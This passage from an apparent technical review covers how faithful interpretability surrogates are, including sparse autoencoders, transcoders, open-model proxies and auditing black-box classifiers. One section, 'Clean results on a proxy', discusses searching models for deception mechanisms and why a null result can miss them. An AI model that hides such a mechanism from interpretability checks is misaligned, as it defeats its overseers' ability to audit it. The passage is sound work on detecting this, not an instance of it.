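They found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java to predict the next character of code. The simplified copies matched these models less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest where the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on such names to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because ordinary code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. All of these models were small, and the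 researchers simplified only one component at a time.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations. As in older networks, each number may help represent several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations x as a list z, usually much longer, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the activations from z:

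$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero, and training adjusts the weights W and the constants b until the rebuilt activations x̂ are close to x. Each entry of z is called a feature. Researchers name each feature, for example "medical terms", after looking at the texts in which it is active. The autoencoder in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has 6,144 features, of which at most eight can be active at once. The reason for this restriction, according to *Position* (2025), is that a large collection of text covers many concepts, but a single sentence contains only a few.

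Suppose a layer has just two activations, which are (3, 4) for some token. An autoencoder could rebuild them exactly from two features, as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or from one, as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The second uses fewer active features, so training favours it if similar activations are common in the autoencoder's training text. If they are rare, the autoencoder may not learn a separate feature for them. The features therefore depend on the text as well as on the language model.

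A transcoder has the same structure as an autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. This makes it easier to trace how features in one layer affect those in the next. Replacing every MLP with its transcoder gives a "replacement model", in which researchers can follow a calculation from beginning to end. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders were at least as faithful and interpretable as autoencoders in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

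Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that researchers underestimated how big a change it was to move from autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder describes what the activations contain, while a transcoder imitates a calculation and may get the right results by a different method.

Olah's example is a network that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs. Transcoders fitted to random inputs learned the correct method, with one feature for each input's positive values and another for its negative values. Olah then made 5% of the inputs the same vector, p, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The new transcoder had a feature that activated only on p and produced the whole answer. The network does not treat p specially. The transcoder learned the feature because it reduced the number of active features needed for a common input from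 three to one.

Testing the transcoder on p would not reveal the problem, because its answer there is correct. A small change to p would. Suppose the special feature adds up the first three inputs, subtracts 2, and writes the result to the first three outputs (or zero if the result is negative). The first three outputs would then be:

| First three inputs | Network | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
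| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

Changing the first input affects only the first output in the network, but all three outputs in the transcoder. The table of such effects, with an entry for each pair of input and output, is called the Jacobian. When Olah also trained the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian, the special feature disappeared, though some of the other features became slightly distorted. Olah describes these results as very preliminary and does not expect an exact match to be desirable in real language models.

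A transcoder can also leave out a step of the network's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a variant in which a feature can contribute to the outputs of later layers as well as its own. The researchers built a network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with the two XORs in the first layer and the AND in the second. They fitted a cross-layer transcoder to all sixteen possible inputs, and it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer served as a lookup table of the final answers.

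The transcoder correctly identifies which inputs matter but gets the steps between input and output wrong. Its fidelity was 100% on every possible input, so testing outputs on those inputs could not have exposed the error. Cutting the connection between the layers does expose it, because the original network then stops working.

The researchers blame the way training rewards sparsity. Activating another feature in the second layer adds a penalty, while letting an active first-layer feature contribute to a later layer adds almost none. In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. This would be expected if the cross-layer transcoder skipped steps, but the evidence is indirect because nobody knows what steps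 GPT-2 takes.

Evidence from other models is mixed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures how well the Jacobians of six transcoders match those of Google's Gemma 3 models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the models' own neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model whose true features are known by design, and there the transcoder's features had an average similarity to the true ones 52.6% higher than an autoencoder's did.

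### How the fitting data shape the features

Fitting an autoencoder requires running text through the language model, and the choice of text affects which features appear. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a research post from 2024, compares two autoencoders for the same small chat model, one fitted to web text and the other to conversations with chatbots. The researchers then looked for the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests.

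A single feature from the chat autoencoder approximated this direction better than 32 features from the web autoencoder combined. The researchers suggest that harmful requests are too rare in web text for the web autoencoder to learn a separate feature for them. This difference between the autoencoders was hard to see from their overall scores. On conversations, the chat autoencoder accounted for 81% of the variation in the activations and the web autoencoder for 75%.

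The data mattered more than the model. The researchers also fitted an autoencoder to conversations run through the base model, the version before chat training. It captured the chat model's refusal direction better than an autoencoder fitted to web text run through the chat model. The study covers one small model, with one autoencoder for each combination of model and data.

The amount of data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted autoencoders to between 5 million and 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as reproduced if it had a close counterpart in the autoencoder fitted to 500 million. For Google's Gemma 2 2B and two designs of autoencoder, the shares were:

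| Tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The smaller autoencoder runs reconstructed the activations almost as well as the largest, so good reconstruction does not mean that the features are stable. In one case, the best match for a feature that responded to medical terms was a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

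Ghosh and colleagues also compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as diverse as possible, which contained too many unusually large activations. The diverse samples usually gave worse reconstructions, but in 79% of comparisons their features were easier to describe in words. Features that are easy to name may therefore come from an unrepresentative sample, so a clear name is weak evidence that the model uses the feature.

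In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the data identical and changed only the random numbers that set the starting weights. For one autoencoder with about 131,000 features, fitted to a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were the same in both runs. They conclude that the features are a useful way to break down the activations, but not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. It is therefore unreasonable to expect the shares in the table to reach 100%.

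Someone without the training data can have the model write its own text. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) did this in *FaithfulSAE* by giving models only the marker that begins a document. They fitted autoencoders to this text and to web text, then counted "fake features", which are active on more than a tenth of random token sequences. The self-written text produced a smaller share of fake features in five of seven models. However, in four of five models, its features were less stable across random starts than those from either of two web datasets. In the fifth, GPT-2, their stability fell between the two. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 9% to 11% of the features were the same in both runs with any of the three datasets. So it is not clear that self-written text is better than web text, which probably resembles much of what these models learned from.

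A feature that works on one kind of text may also fail on another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports that features indicating whether a question is answerable transferred inconsistently to new kinds of questions.

### Open models in place of closed ones

Autoencoders and transcoders require access to the model's activations, which the owners of closed models do not provide. Researchers therefore often study an open model and hope that the results also apply to closed ones. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) tested how well eleven models could stand in for one another. They included open models from the Llama and Qwen families and closed ones from OpenAI and Google.

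The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage. For each question, the researchers recorded the model's log-odds, ln(P(yes)/P(no)), then removed one sentence at a time from the passage and measured the change. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 with the full passage and 0.6 without one sentence, the log-odds fall from 2.2 to 0.4, so the effect of that sentence is 1.8.

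They measured the agreement between two models by r², the squared correlation, which is 1 when one model's numbers are an exact linear function of the other's. The median over all pairs of models was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of sentences. For pairs of one open and one closed model, the medians were 0.669 and 0.404. This suggests that models often agree on an answer while relying on different sentences.

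But part of this contrast comes from the questions. Capable models tend to give high log-odds when the correct answer is yes and low ones when it is no. This creates two clusters, and the distance between the clusters raises r² even if the models agree little within each. The distance has no such influence on the effects of sentences, because each effect is a difference between two log-odds for the same question. Separating the questions by their correct answer removes most of the contrast:

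| Questions | Agreement on answers | Agreement on effects of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Yes, and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| No, and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The contrast reverses in the last two rows, so the results do not show that models generally agree more about answers than about reasons. However, these rows include only questions on which both models' log-odds fall on the same side of zero, and this narrower range lowers the correlation between answers. Agreement about the sentences is modest however the questions are divided. Measurement noise does not explain this, since repeated measurements put the highest achievable agreement at 0.913 or more. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, agreement fell to 0.168.

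Similar internal activity did not make one model a reliable surrogate for another either. The open models' attention patterns were very similar, with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention to a sentence explained almost none of the variation in that sentence's effect on another model (r² = 0.002).

Chlenski and colleagues used an open model, Qwen 2.5 14B, to predict which sentence of the passage most influenced GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On the third of questions where a single sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, the prediction was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence by word overlap and 29% for chance. On the remaining questions, Qwen's prediction was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the questions where its prediction was right.

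These tests need the probabilities of the answers, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 family, which don't provide them to users.

### Why another study reports over 90%

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, report that cheap models can explain expensive ones with over 90% fidelity and at about 11% of the cost. This sounds incompatible with an agreement of 0.451, but it measures something else. Their procedure has three steps:

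1. Fit a local surrogate to the cheap model's answers on 1,000 altered versions of an input, using LIME or a similar method called Kernel SHAP.
2. Measure how often this surrogate gives the same answer as the expensive model on altered versions of the input.
3. Divide by the score of a surrogate fitted to the expensive model itself.

So the 90% is relative. If the surrogate fitted to the expensive model matched that model 80% of the time, and the one fitted to the cheap model matched the expensive model 74% of the time, the reported fidelity would be 92.5%.

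Liu and colleagues also screen out unsuitable cases. They use a cheap model for a task only if a statistical test on up to 50 examples indicates that it reaches 90% of the score of direct explanations. Even then, they use it only for inputs on which both models give the same answer, and pay for direct explanations of the rest. This screening partly accounts for any result above 90%. Chlenski and colleagues, by contrast, kept all the questions in their main result.

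The remaining difference is between matching answers and matching reasons. Take a film review containing the words "dull" and "lifeless", and two invented models that each call it negative if their score is below zero:

| Words left in the review | Score from model A | Score from model B | Answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull, lifeless | −2.5 | −2.5 | negative |
| dull | −1.5 | −0.5 | negative |
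| lifeless | −0.5 | −1.5 | negative |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | positive |

Models A and B give the same output on all four versions, so a surrogate that perfectly imitates A has 100% fidelity to B. But "dull" counts twice as much as "lifeless" in A and only half as much as "lifeless" in B. Someone who used A to explain B would name the wrong word as more important.

For some purposes this hardly matters. Liu and colleagues used explanations from cheap models to decide which examples to cut from GPT-4o's prompts, and could cut about 92% as much as they could using GPT-4o's own explanations. In another test, they planted misleading examples in prompts for judging the sentiment of film reviews, then removed those that the cheap model's explanations marked as harmful. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using its own explanations and 87.1% after random deletions. Both tests measured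 the outcome on GPT-4o, so a poor explanation would have led to a visibly poor result. An auditor who wants to know why GPT-4o gave a particular answer can't check the explanation this way.

### Clean results on a proxy

Safety researchers would like to use surrogates to find out whether a model has a dangerous mechanism, such as one for deceiving its users. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists this among the field's open problems. Even if researchers find no deception mechanism in a surrogate, the original model may still contain one, because the two can produce the same outputs by different calculations.

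The proxy may lack the mechanism because the text used to fit it contained too few examples, as can happen with refusals when the proxy is fitted on web text. A cross-layer transcoder may have bypassed the step in question. An open model may never have acquired a mechanism that the closed model has.

A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that a model lacks a mechanism if the search usually finds the mechanism when it is present. Suppose that 10% of models have the mechanism and that the search never reports one that isn't there. If the search detects the mechanism in 60% of the models that have it, finding nothing lowers the probability that a model has it from 10% to about 4%. If the search detects it in only 10% of them, the probability is still about 9%. Researchers could estimate the detection rate by searching models in which they had deliberately planted a mechanism, though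 a planted mechanism may be easier to find than one that arose in training.

Positive findings are easier to check if researchers can intervene in the original model. In one experiment, a replacement model suggested that Claude worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying Texas. The researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and Claude itself answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this evidence is partly independent of the replacement model, since a misleading replacement would tend to predict effects that do not occur in the original. Researchers cannot run this kind of test when a search finds nothing, because they have no features to intervene on.

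Barez and colleagues recommend a more systematic version of this test, in which researchers swap internal values between inputs, as Méloux and colleagues did with their XOR networks, and check whether the original behaves as the proxy predicts. Researchers could also train proxies to pass such tests. The review adds that reports should state how much of the model the search covered, for example that it found no deception circuit among the highest-scoring 10% of components and connections. Outsiders cannot insert internal values into a closed model, so they can test an explanation only by changing the model's input and comparing its answers.

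## What can and cannot be checked without the training data

Marton and colleagues conclude from the credit card case that without the training data, "it is not possible to identify these misconceptions", because nobody can calculate fidelity on real inputs. This is true for someone who can only query the network and knows nothing about the people it classifies. However, queries alone can reveal errors that don't depend on which inputs are common, and published statistics or a few hundred real records may be enough to reveal the others.

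### One network, two populations

The argument for the claim works for any network and surrogate that agree on some inputs and disagree on others. Imagine that a bank uses the loan network from the first section in two towns:

- In Town A, every applicant earns between 60,000 and 80,000 and has at most one late payment. The network and the tree both predict "repay" for everyone, so the tree's fidelity is 100%.
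- In Town B, every applicant earns between 26,000 and 29,000 and has no late payments. The network predicts "repay" for everyone and the tree predicts "default", so the tree's fidelity is 0%.

An auditor who queries the network gets the same outputs in both towns, because an output depends only on the network and the input. Any fidelity estimate based on those outputs must therefore be the same for both towns, and it will be wrong by at least 50 percentage points for one of them, however many queries the auditor makes.

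Let D again be the set of inputs on which the network and the surrogate disagree, so that fidelity is 1 − P(D). With enough queries, the auditor can map D in great detail. But P(D) also depends on how often real inputs fall in D, which the auditor cannot learn from the network's answers.

Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Conditional Averages* that an algorithm learning to predict the average label in a region around each input can fail even if it knows every input's label in advance. This is because the averages also depend on how common the inputs are. If the label records whether a network and its surrogate agree, each average is the surrogate's fidelity in one region.

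The two towns show that queries cannot guarantee a good estimate of fidelity, but some populations can still be more plausible than others. Developers usually train a network on people like those it will serve, and its weights may contain traces of the training data.

### What queries alone can settle

The argument does not apply to claims about all possible inputs, such as the credit card tree's rule about payments above 373,000, because a single invented counterexample would refute them. If someone proves that a surrogate matches the network on every possible input, as is possible for some tree ensembles, D is empty and fidelity is 100% in any population.

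Queries can also reveal wrong-feature errors. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) call a property testable if any two models that give the same answer to every input also have the same value of the property. They prove that sensitivity to a feature is testable. A model is sensitive to a feature if changing that feature alone changes the model's answer for at least one input.

The simplest test is to draw random pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature and compare the network's answers. If the answers differ for a fraction ε of all such pairs, about (1/ε) ln(1/δ) pairs are enough to find a difference with probability 1 − δ. For ε = 1% and a probability of 95%, that is about 300 pairs, or 600 queries.

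One pair with different answers proves that the network uses the feature. Finding no such pair among 300 is weaker evidence that it doesn't. A network might use repayment status only for clients with a certain combination of bills and payments, and that combination could be rare among random pairs but common among real clients. A negative result therefore depends on the choice of queries, just as a fidelity score does.

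### What published summaries add

Auditors usually know something about the population. Suppose a bank keeps its records secret but publishes the mean and standard deviation of each feature. OpenML, a public dataset repository, lists these figures for the credit card data. The mean payment in September was 5,664 New Taiwan dollars, with a standard deviation of 16,563.

Payments cannot be negative, so if 2% of clients had paid more than 373,000, the mean would have been at least 7,460. The actual mean limits the share of such clients to 5,664/373,000, or 1.5%. This is Markov's inequality. Cantelli's inequality also uses the standard deviation σ and gives a lower limit. With μ for the mean and t for the threshold, it is

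$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(t-\mu)^2} = \frac{16{,}563^2}{16{,}563^2+367{,}336^2} \approx 0.2\%$$

Quantiles are simpler to use. In April, the other month in which the payment may have been made, 95% of clients paid less than 17,400, so at most 5% can have paid more than 373,000. The 99.9th percentile would have lowered this limit to 0.1%. An auditor could therefore have seen, without access to any client's records, that the rule at the top of the tree was irrelevant to almost all clients.

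Summaries can even set an upper limit on fidelity. When two models agree about a client, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy must come from clients on whom they disagree:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_P(g) \le 1 - |\,\mathrm{acc}(f) - \mathrm{acc}(g)\,|$$

For the credit card tree, the calculation goes as follows:

1. A client reaches the "Default" leaf at the far left by meeting at most three conditions. All but 72 of the 30,000 clients reach it, so each condition excludes at most 72 clients. Detailed quantiles for each feature would show this.
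2. Together, the conditions exclude at most 216 clients, or 0.7%. The tree therefore predicts "Default" for at least 99.3% of clients.
3. Only 22.1% of clients defaulted, so the tree is right about at most 22.8% of them.
4. The network is right about 78.3%, so the tree's fidelity is at most 1 − (0.783 − 0.228), or about 45%.

The true figure was 25.3%, but a limit of 45% would have been enough to reject a surrogate that scored 82.7% on the queries. The auditor would need detailed quantiles, the default rate and the network's accuracy. The accuracy would probably have to come from the company, which might exaggerate it. Still, this is a counterexample to the claim that nobody can identify the misconception without the training data.

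The method works here because the tree makes the same prediction for nearly everyone. It would not work for a surrogate about as accurate as the network, since two equally accurate models can make different predictions for many people.

Separate summaries also do not show which values occur together. According to *Dataset statistics* (2022), a public profile of the same records, 23.9% of clients paid nothing in April, and between 17.5% and 22.3% paid nothing in each of the other five months. If payments in different months were independent, only about two of the 30,000 clients would have paid nothing in all six, so an auditor who drew each feature separately would almost never generate such a client. The real number is probably much higher, because someone who does not use the card has nothing to pay.

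A written description of the data can also help with checking a model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on records of stroke patients and made 24 copies with planted flaws. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, could query each of them but had no access to patient records. Its instructions described the patients in general terms, such as adults who had joined a trial within 48 hours of a stroke, and explained the 25 inputs.

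The surrogates that GPT-6 Astra wrote had a mean R² of 0.976 against the models' outputs for real patients, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's surrogate fitted to the real training inputs. GPT-6 Astra also found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, but 15% of the problems it reported in a checkable form were not in the models.

These results may not carry over to credit card data. Of the 25 inputs, 21 are yes-or-no questions, which leave less room for unrealistic values than payments do. The trial's data are public, so GPT-6 Astra may have known what typical patients look like. Its surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, so they are hard to read. Most importantly, knowing about the population helped GPT-6 Astra produce a faithful surrogate but did not show that the surrogate was faithful. Liu and Yang measured the figure of 0.976 on real patients, and GPT-6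 Astra could not have calculated it.

### How many real records are enough

An auditor can estimate fidelity directly by running the surrogate and the network on a random sample of real inputs, such as a bank's current applicants. The sample does not have to come from the training data. The auditor also does not need to know what later happened to the applicants, because fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's.

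Hoeffding's inequality gives the necessary sample size. If F is the true fidelity and F̂ is the share of n random records on which the two models agree, then

$$\Pr\big(|\hat F - F| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which requires n ≥ ln(40)/(2t²):

| Margin of error | Real records needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 185 |
| 5 points | 738 |
| 1 point | 18,445 |

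The formula does not depend on the number of features or the size of the network, so 185 records are enough even for a very large network. But the auditor must draw the records independently and at random, and must choose the surrogate before seeing them. Picking the best of many surrogates on the same sample would inflate its score.

Testing the credit card tree on ten random clients would probably have been enough to expose it. A surrogate with 82.7% fidelity would match the network on five or fewer of the ten only 1.8% of the time, while one with 25.3% fidelity would do so 98% of the time.

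Detecting small differences takes many more records. The I-Net's tree beat the constant surrogate by about one point, a difference too small to detect reliably with a sample of 185 or 738 records. An auditor who wants separate scores accurate to within 10 points for each of five groups needs 185 records from each group.

If the network and the surrogate agree on all n records in the sample, the auditor can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 3/n of real inputs, which is 1% for 300 records. The auditor can use the same calculation to check a rule's relevance. If none of 300 random clients has paid more than 373,000, such clients probably make up less than 1% of the population.

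### Substitute data and its risks

An auditor who cannot get real records might use a public dataset about similar people, such as another bank's clients. The surrogate's fidelity can be lower on the real records than on the public dataset, by up to the total variation distance between the two distributions.

The auditor does not know the distance, but published summaries can show that it is large. If only 5% of the clients in the substitute data had paid nothing in April, compared with 23.9% in the real data, the distance would be at least 0.189. Summaries of single features cannot show that the distance is small, because two populations can match on every feature separately and still combine the features differently.

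Another weakness of public data is that the company can obtain them too. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company that knows the test data in advance can prepare a model specifically to pass the test. One such model was more than 99% accurate on the test data but less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same population.

A company that supplies its own surrogate could similarly use public data, by choosing a surrogate that matches the network only on those data. Luck and colleagues recommend testing on data that are independent of both the model and its training data. They also warn against reusing test data that the company has already seen.

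### Tests run by the owner of the data

The auditor does not need to see the records if the owner of the records runs the test. An auditor could send the credit card tree to the bank, and the bank could reply with a single number, 25.3%. The number reveals very little about any client, but the auditor has to trust the bank.

Spot checks let an auditor rely less on the bank's word. Suppose the auditor has a sample of real inputs and the bank reports whether the two models agree on each. If the bank misreports 5% of these results, rechecking 60 at random gives the auditor about a 95% chance of catching at least one false result.

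*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) works out how much the owner's help can reduce the auditor's work in general. Let g be the gap between a score the auditor must accept and one the auditor must reject. With the owner's help, the number of inputs the auditor has to evaluate is proportional to 1/g instead of 1/g², so reducing the gap from 10 points to 1 multiplies that number by 10 rather than 100.

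However, unless the true score is close to 0% or 100%, the auditor still needs a number of fresh real inputs proportional to 1/g², as in Hoeffding's inequality. The saving is therefore most useful when judging each answer is expensive, for example if it requires a doctor. Comparing a network's answer with a tree's is usually easy, and getting the records is harder. Couteau and colleagues show that far fewer inputs are enough if both sides use the same artificial-input generator, but the result applies only to artificial inputs.

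Cryptography can also let other people check the owner's calculations without revealing the network's weights. The owner first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights so that the owner cannot change them later unnoticed. A zero-knowledge proof then convinces other people that the owner did a calculation correctly with those weights.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines commitments and proofs to check LIME explanations. For each client, the bank supplies the network's answer, the explanation and a proof that it calculated the explanation with the committed weights. The bank and the client each contribute a random number, and together these determine the inputs that LIME samples, so the bank cannot pick inputs that make its network look good. For small networks on three datasets, including the credit card data, making a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes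 and checking it took about 0.12 seconds.

ExpProof guarantees that the bank followed the procedure, but not that the explanation is faithful to the network. The procedure uses artificial inputs around the client, so a valid proof can accompany an explanation with low fidelity on real clients. ExpProof also does not stop a bank from training its network to produce innocent-looking explanations for biased decisions.

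A proof about real records would be more useful here. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, describe a system called ZkAudit that makes this possible:

1. The owner commits to the training data and the weights, and proves that training on those data produced those weights.
2. The auditor chooses a calculation to run on the data and the weights.
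3. The owner publishes the result with a proof that it is correct.

The audit could calculate a surrogate's fidelity on the training data. The auditor would then learn, without seeing the data, the score that Marton and colleagues consider unobtainable. The proof of training would prevent the owner from using an unrelated dataset for the test. An audit cost as little as $10 for a small recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier.

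Many proposed schemes are simpler and do not prove how the owner trained the network. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), a proof of testing shows that the score comes from the committed model and the declared test data. It does not show that the test data describe real clients. Even ZkAudit does not protect against an owner who manipulates the training data before committing to them.

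The model that Luck and colleagues certified as 99% accurate would have had a valid proof, because the arithmetic was correct. They examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. A proof also applies only to a particular set of records, so it can become outdated when the population changes. A fidelity score cannot reveal a wrong-feature error, so a proof that the score is correct cannot reveal one either.

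These methods currently require too much computation for all but fairly small models. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers are infeasible for the largest models for this reason, and that none of the four vendors it examined offers them.

### Checking explanations of individual decisions

Without such proofs, clients could try to check a bank's explanations by pooling the answers and explanations they receive. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies whether this can work. The auditor in the paper receives a random sample of real clients, with the network's answer and an explanation for each, but cannot query the network. The explanation for a client x is a region R_x around the client and a simple classifier g_x that is supposed to match the network in that region.

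An explanation is bad if g_x disagrees with the network on at least a share γ of the real clients in R_x. The auditor must estimate how many clients received bad explanations. The difficulty depends mainly on the locality λ, the share of all clients who fall in the smallest region. Let ε₁ be the permitted relative error in applying the threshold γ, and ε₂ the permitted error in the final estimate.

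- **Theorem 4.1** gives a lower limit on the number of clients needed. For any auditor, there are a network and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the sample is no larger than

$$\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

where ε is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂, and c₀ and c₁ are constants.

- **Theorem 4.2** gives a sufficient number. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, it is

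$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2}$$

When the permitted errors are small, both numbers grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, because the auditor can check an explanation only against other clients in its region, and a small region contains few. With γ = 0.2 and ε₁ = 0.25, the second term in Theorem 4.2 is 40,000 if the smallest region contains 1% of clients, and 400 million if it contains one client in a million.

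A global surrogate has one region that contains everyone, so every record helps to check it. A few hundred records are therefore enough to estimate the fidelity of one tree, but perhaps not to check thousands of separate explanations.

It is less certain how small the regions are in practice. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which clients lie on three concentric spheres. The network gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other answer on the inner and outer ones. By Theorem 5.1, any linear explanation for a client on the outer sphere is either wrong about at least a sixth of the clients in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all clients, where d is the number of features. With 23 features, as in the credit card data, that limit is one client in 31 billion, so the client would probably be alone in the region even if everyone in the world used the bank.

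Real clients' data does not lie on spheres, and the example does not show that explanations of credit card decisions have such tiny regions. The researchers expect that auditors can check Anchors, a method that looks for large regions, on tabular data with few features. They expect much smaller regions for images, but base this on examples rather than measurements.

They conclude that groups of users cannot guarantee that such explanations are trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. An auditor who could query the network could invent clients within a region and look for disagreements between g_x and the network. But these queries would not show how often g_x is wrong about real clients. Bressan and colleagues found that when there are many separate regions, the auditor can need many real samples even if they know the network's answer to every input.

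### What each kind of access can reveal

The table assumes that the auditor has the surrogate.

| Access | Missed-region error | Wrong-feature error | False rule about all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | No | Yes, by changing one feature at a time | Yes, with a counterexample |
| Queries and weights | Perhaps, if the weights contain traces of the data | Yes | Yes |
| Queries and published summaries | Sometimes, through an upper limit on fidelity | Yes | Yes |
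| Queries and substitute data | Only if the substitute resembles the real population | Yes | Yes |
| Queries and 185 random real records | Yes, with fidelity known to within 10 points | Yes | Yes |
| Real records and the network's answers, without queries | Yes for a global surrogate, often not for local ones | Only if the features differ in some of the records | Only if a record is a counterexample |
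| Fidelity score from the owner | Only if the owner is honest | No | Only if the score covers inputs that break the rule |
| Fidelity score with a cryptographic proof | Yes, if the committed records are genuine and representative | No | Only if the score covers inputs that break the rule |

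## Reading a surrogate from the network's weights

An outsider who has a network's weights can try to derive a surrogate directly from them, without choosing any queries. Marton and colleagues' I-Net does this by turning the weights into a decision tree. On real data, its trees matched the networks better on average than trees fitted to invented queries. But an outsider without real data could not have measured the fidelity of either kind of tree.

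### From formulas to trees

The first I-Nets produced formulas. For each experiment in *xRAI*, Bartelt, Marton and Stuckenschmidt (2020) trained at least 50,000 small networks, each on a formula they had chosen, and then trained an I-Net to recover the formula from a network's weights. Some formulas were Boolean, meaning that each combination of true-or-false inputs makes them either true or false. For these, the I-Net output one number per combination, and a number above 0.5 meant "true".

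With four or five inputs, the I-Net got every combination right. Memorization cannot explain the five-input result, because there are about 4.3 billion five-input formulas and the researchers used 65,536 networks. With six inputs, it got 88% right, compared with 50% for guessing. For polynomials, its average error was 2.43 with four variables and 4.91 with six, compared with 14.94 and 18.97 for random guesses.

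These I-Nets learned to output the formula that a network was supposed to learn. If a network had learned something else, the I-Net might still have output the intended formula. The version for decision trees avoids this by comparing each tree with the network's actual outputs.

### How the I-Net learns

Marton and colleagues trained the I-Net as follows:

1. Generate a dataset of 5,000 cases in the same way as the invented credit card clients, with each feature drawn from one of five families of distributions. Some of its values come from one random set of parameters and the rest from another. Label the first half of the cases Class 0 and the second half Class 1.
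2. Train a network with 128 hidden units on this dataset and store its weights.
3. Repeat until there are 9,000 networks, leaving out datasets whose classes a single flat boundary could separate.
4. Feed each network's weights to the I-Net, score the resulting tree on the data that the network was trained on, and adjust the I-Net to improve the score.

The parameters usually do not change exactly at the halfway point. If 4,000 values of a feature come from the first set of parameters and 1,000 from the second, all of Class 0 and 60% of Class 1 have values from the first set. The feature then gives information about the class but does not determine it.

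The score in step 4 is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities fit a set of answers:

$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[\,y_j \ln g(x_j) + (1-y_j)\ln(1-g(x_j))\,\big]$$

Here M is the number of cases, y_j is the network's output for case x_j, rounded to 0 or 1, and g(x_j) is the tree's probability for Class 1. (The paper omits the minus sign.) If y_j is 1, a leaf with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and a leaf with 0.1 adds 2.30. Training minimizes the average of L over all the networks. L does not use the true class labels, so the I-Net learns to describe what a network does, including its mistakes.

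A tree of depth three has seven splits and eight leaves. For the 23 features of the credit card data, the I-Net encodes it in 330 numbers:

- For each split, 23 numbers indicate which feature to test. The largest one decides.
- For each split, another 23 numbers give a threshold for every feature, and the tree uses the one for the chosen feature. A threshold of 0.7 may make sense for one feature and not for another, so Marton and colleagues found it easier to learn them separately.
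- For each leaf, one number gives the probability of Class 1.

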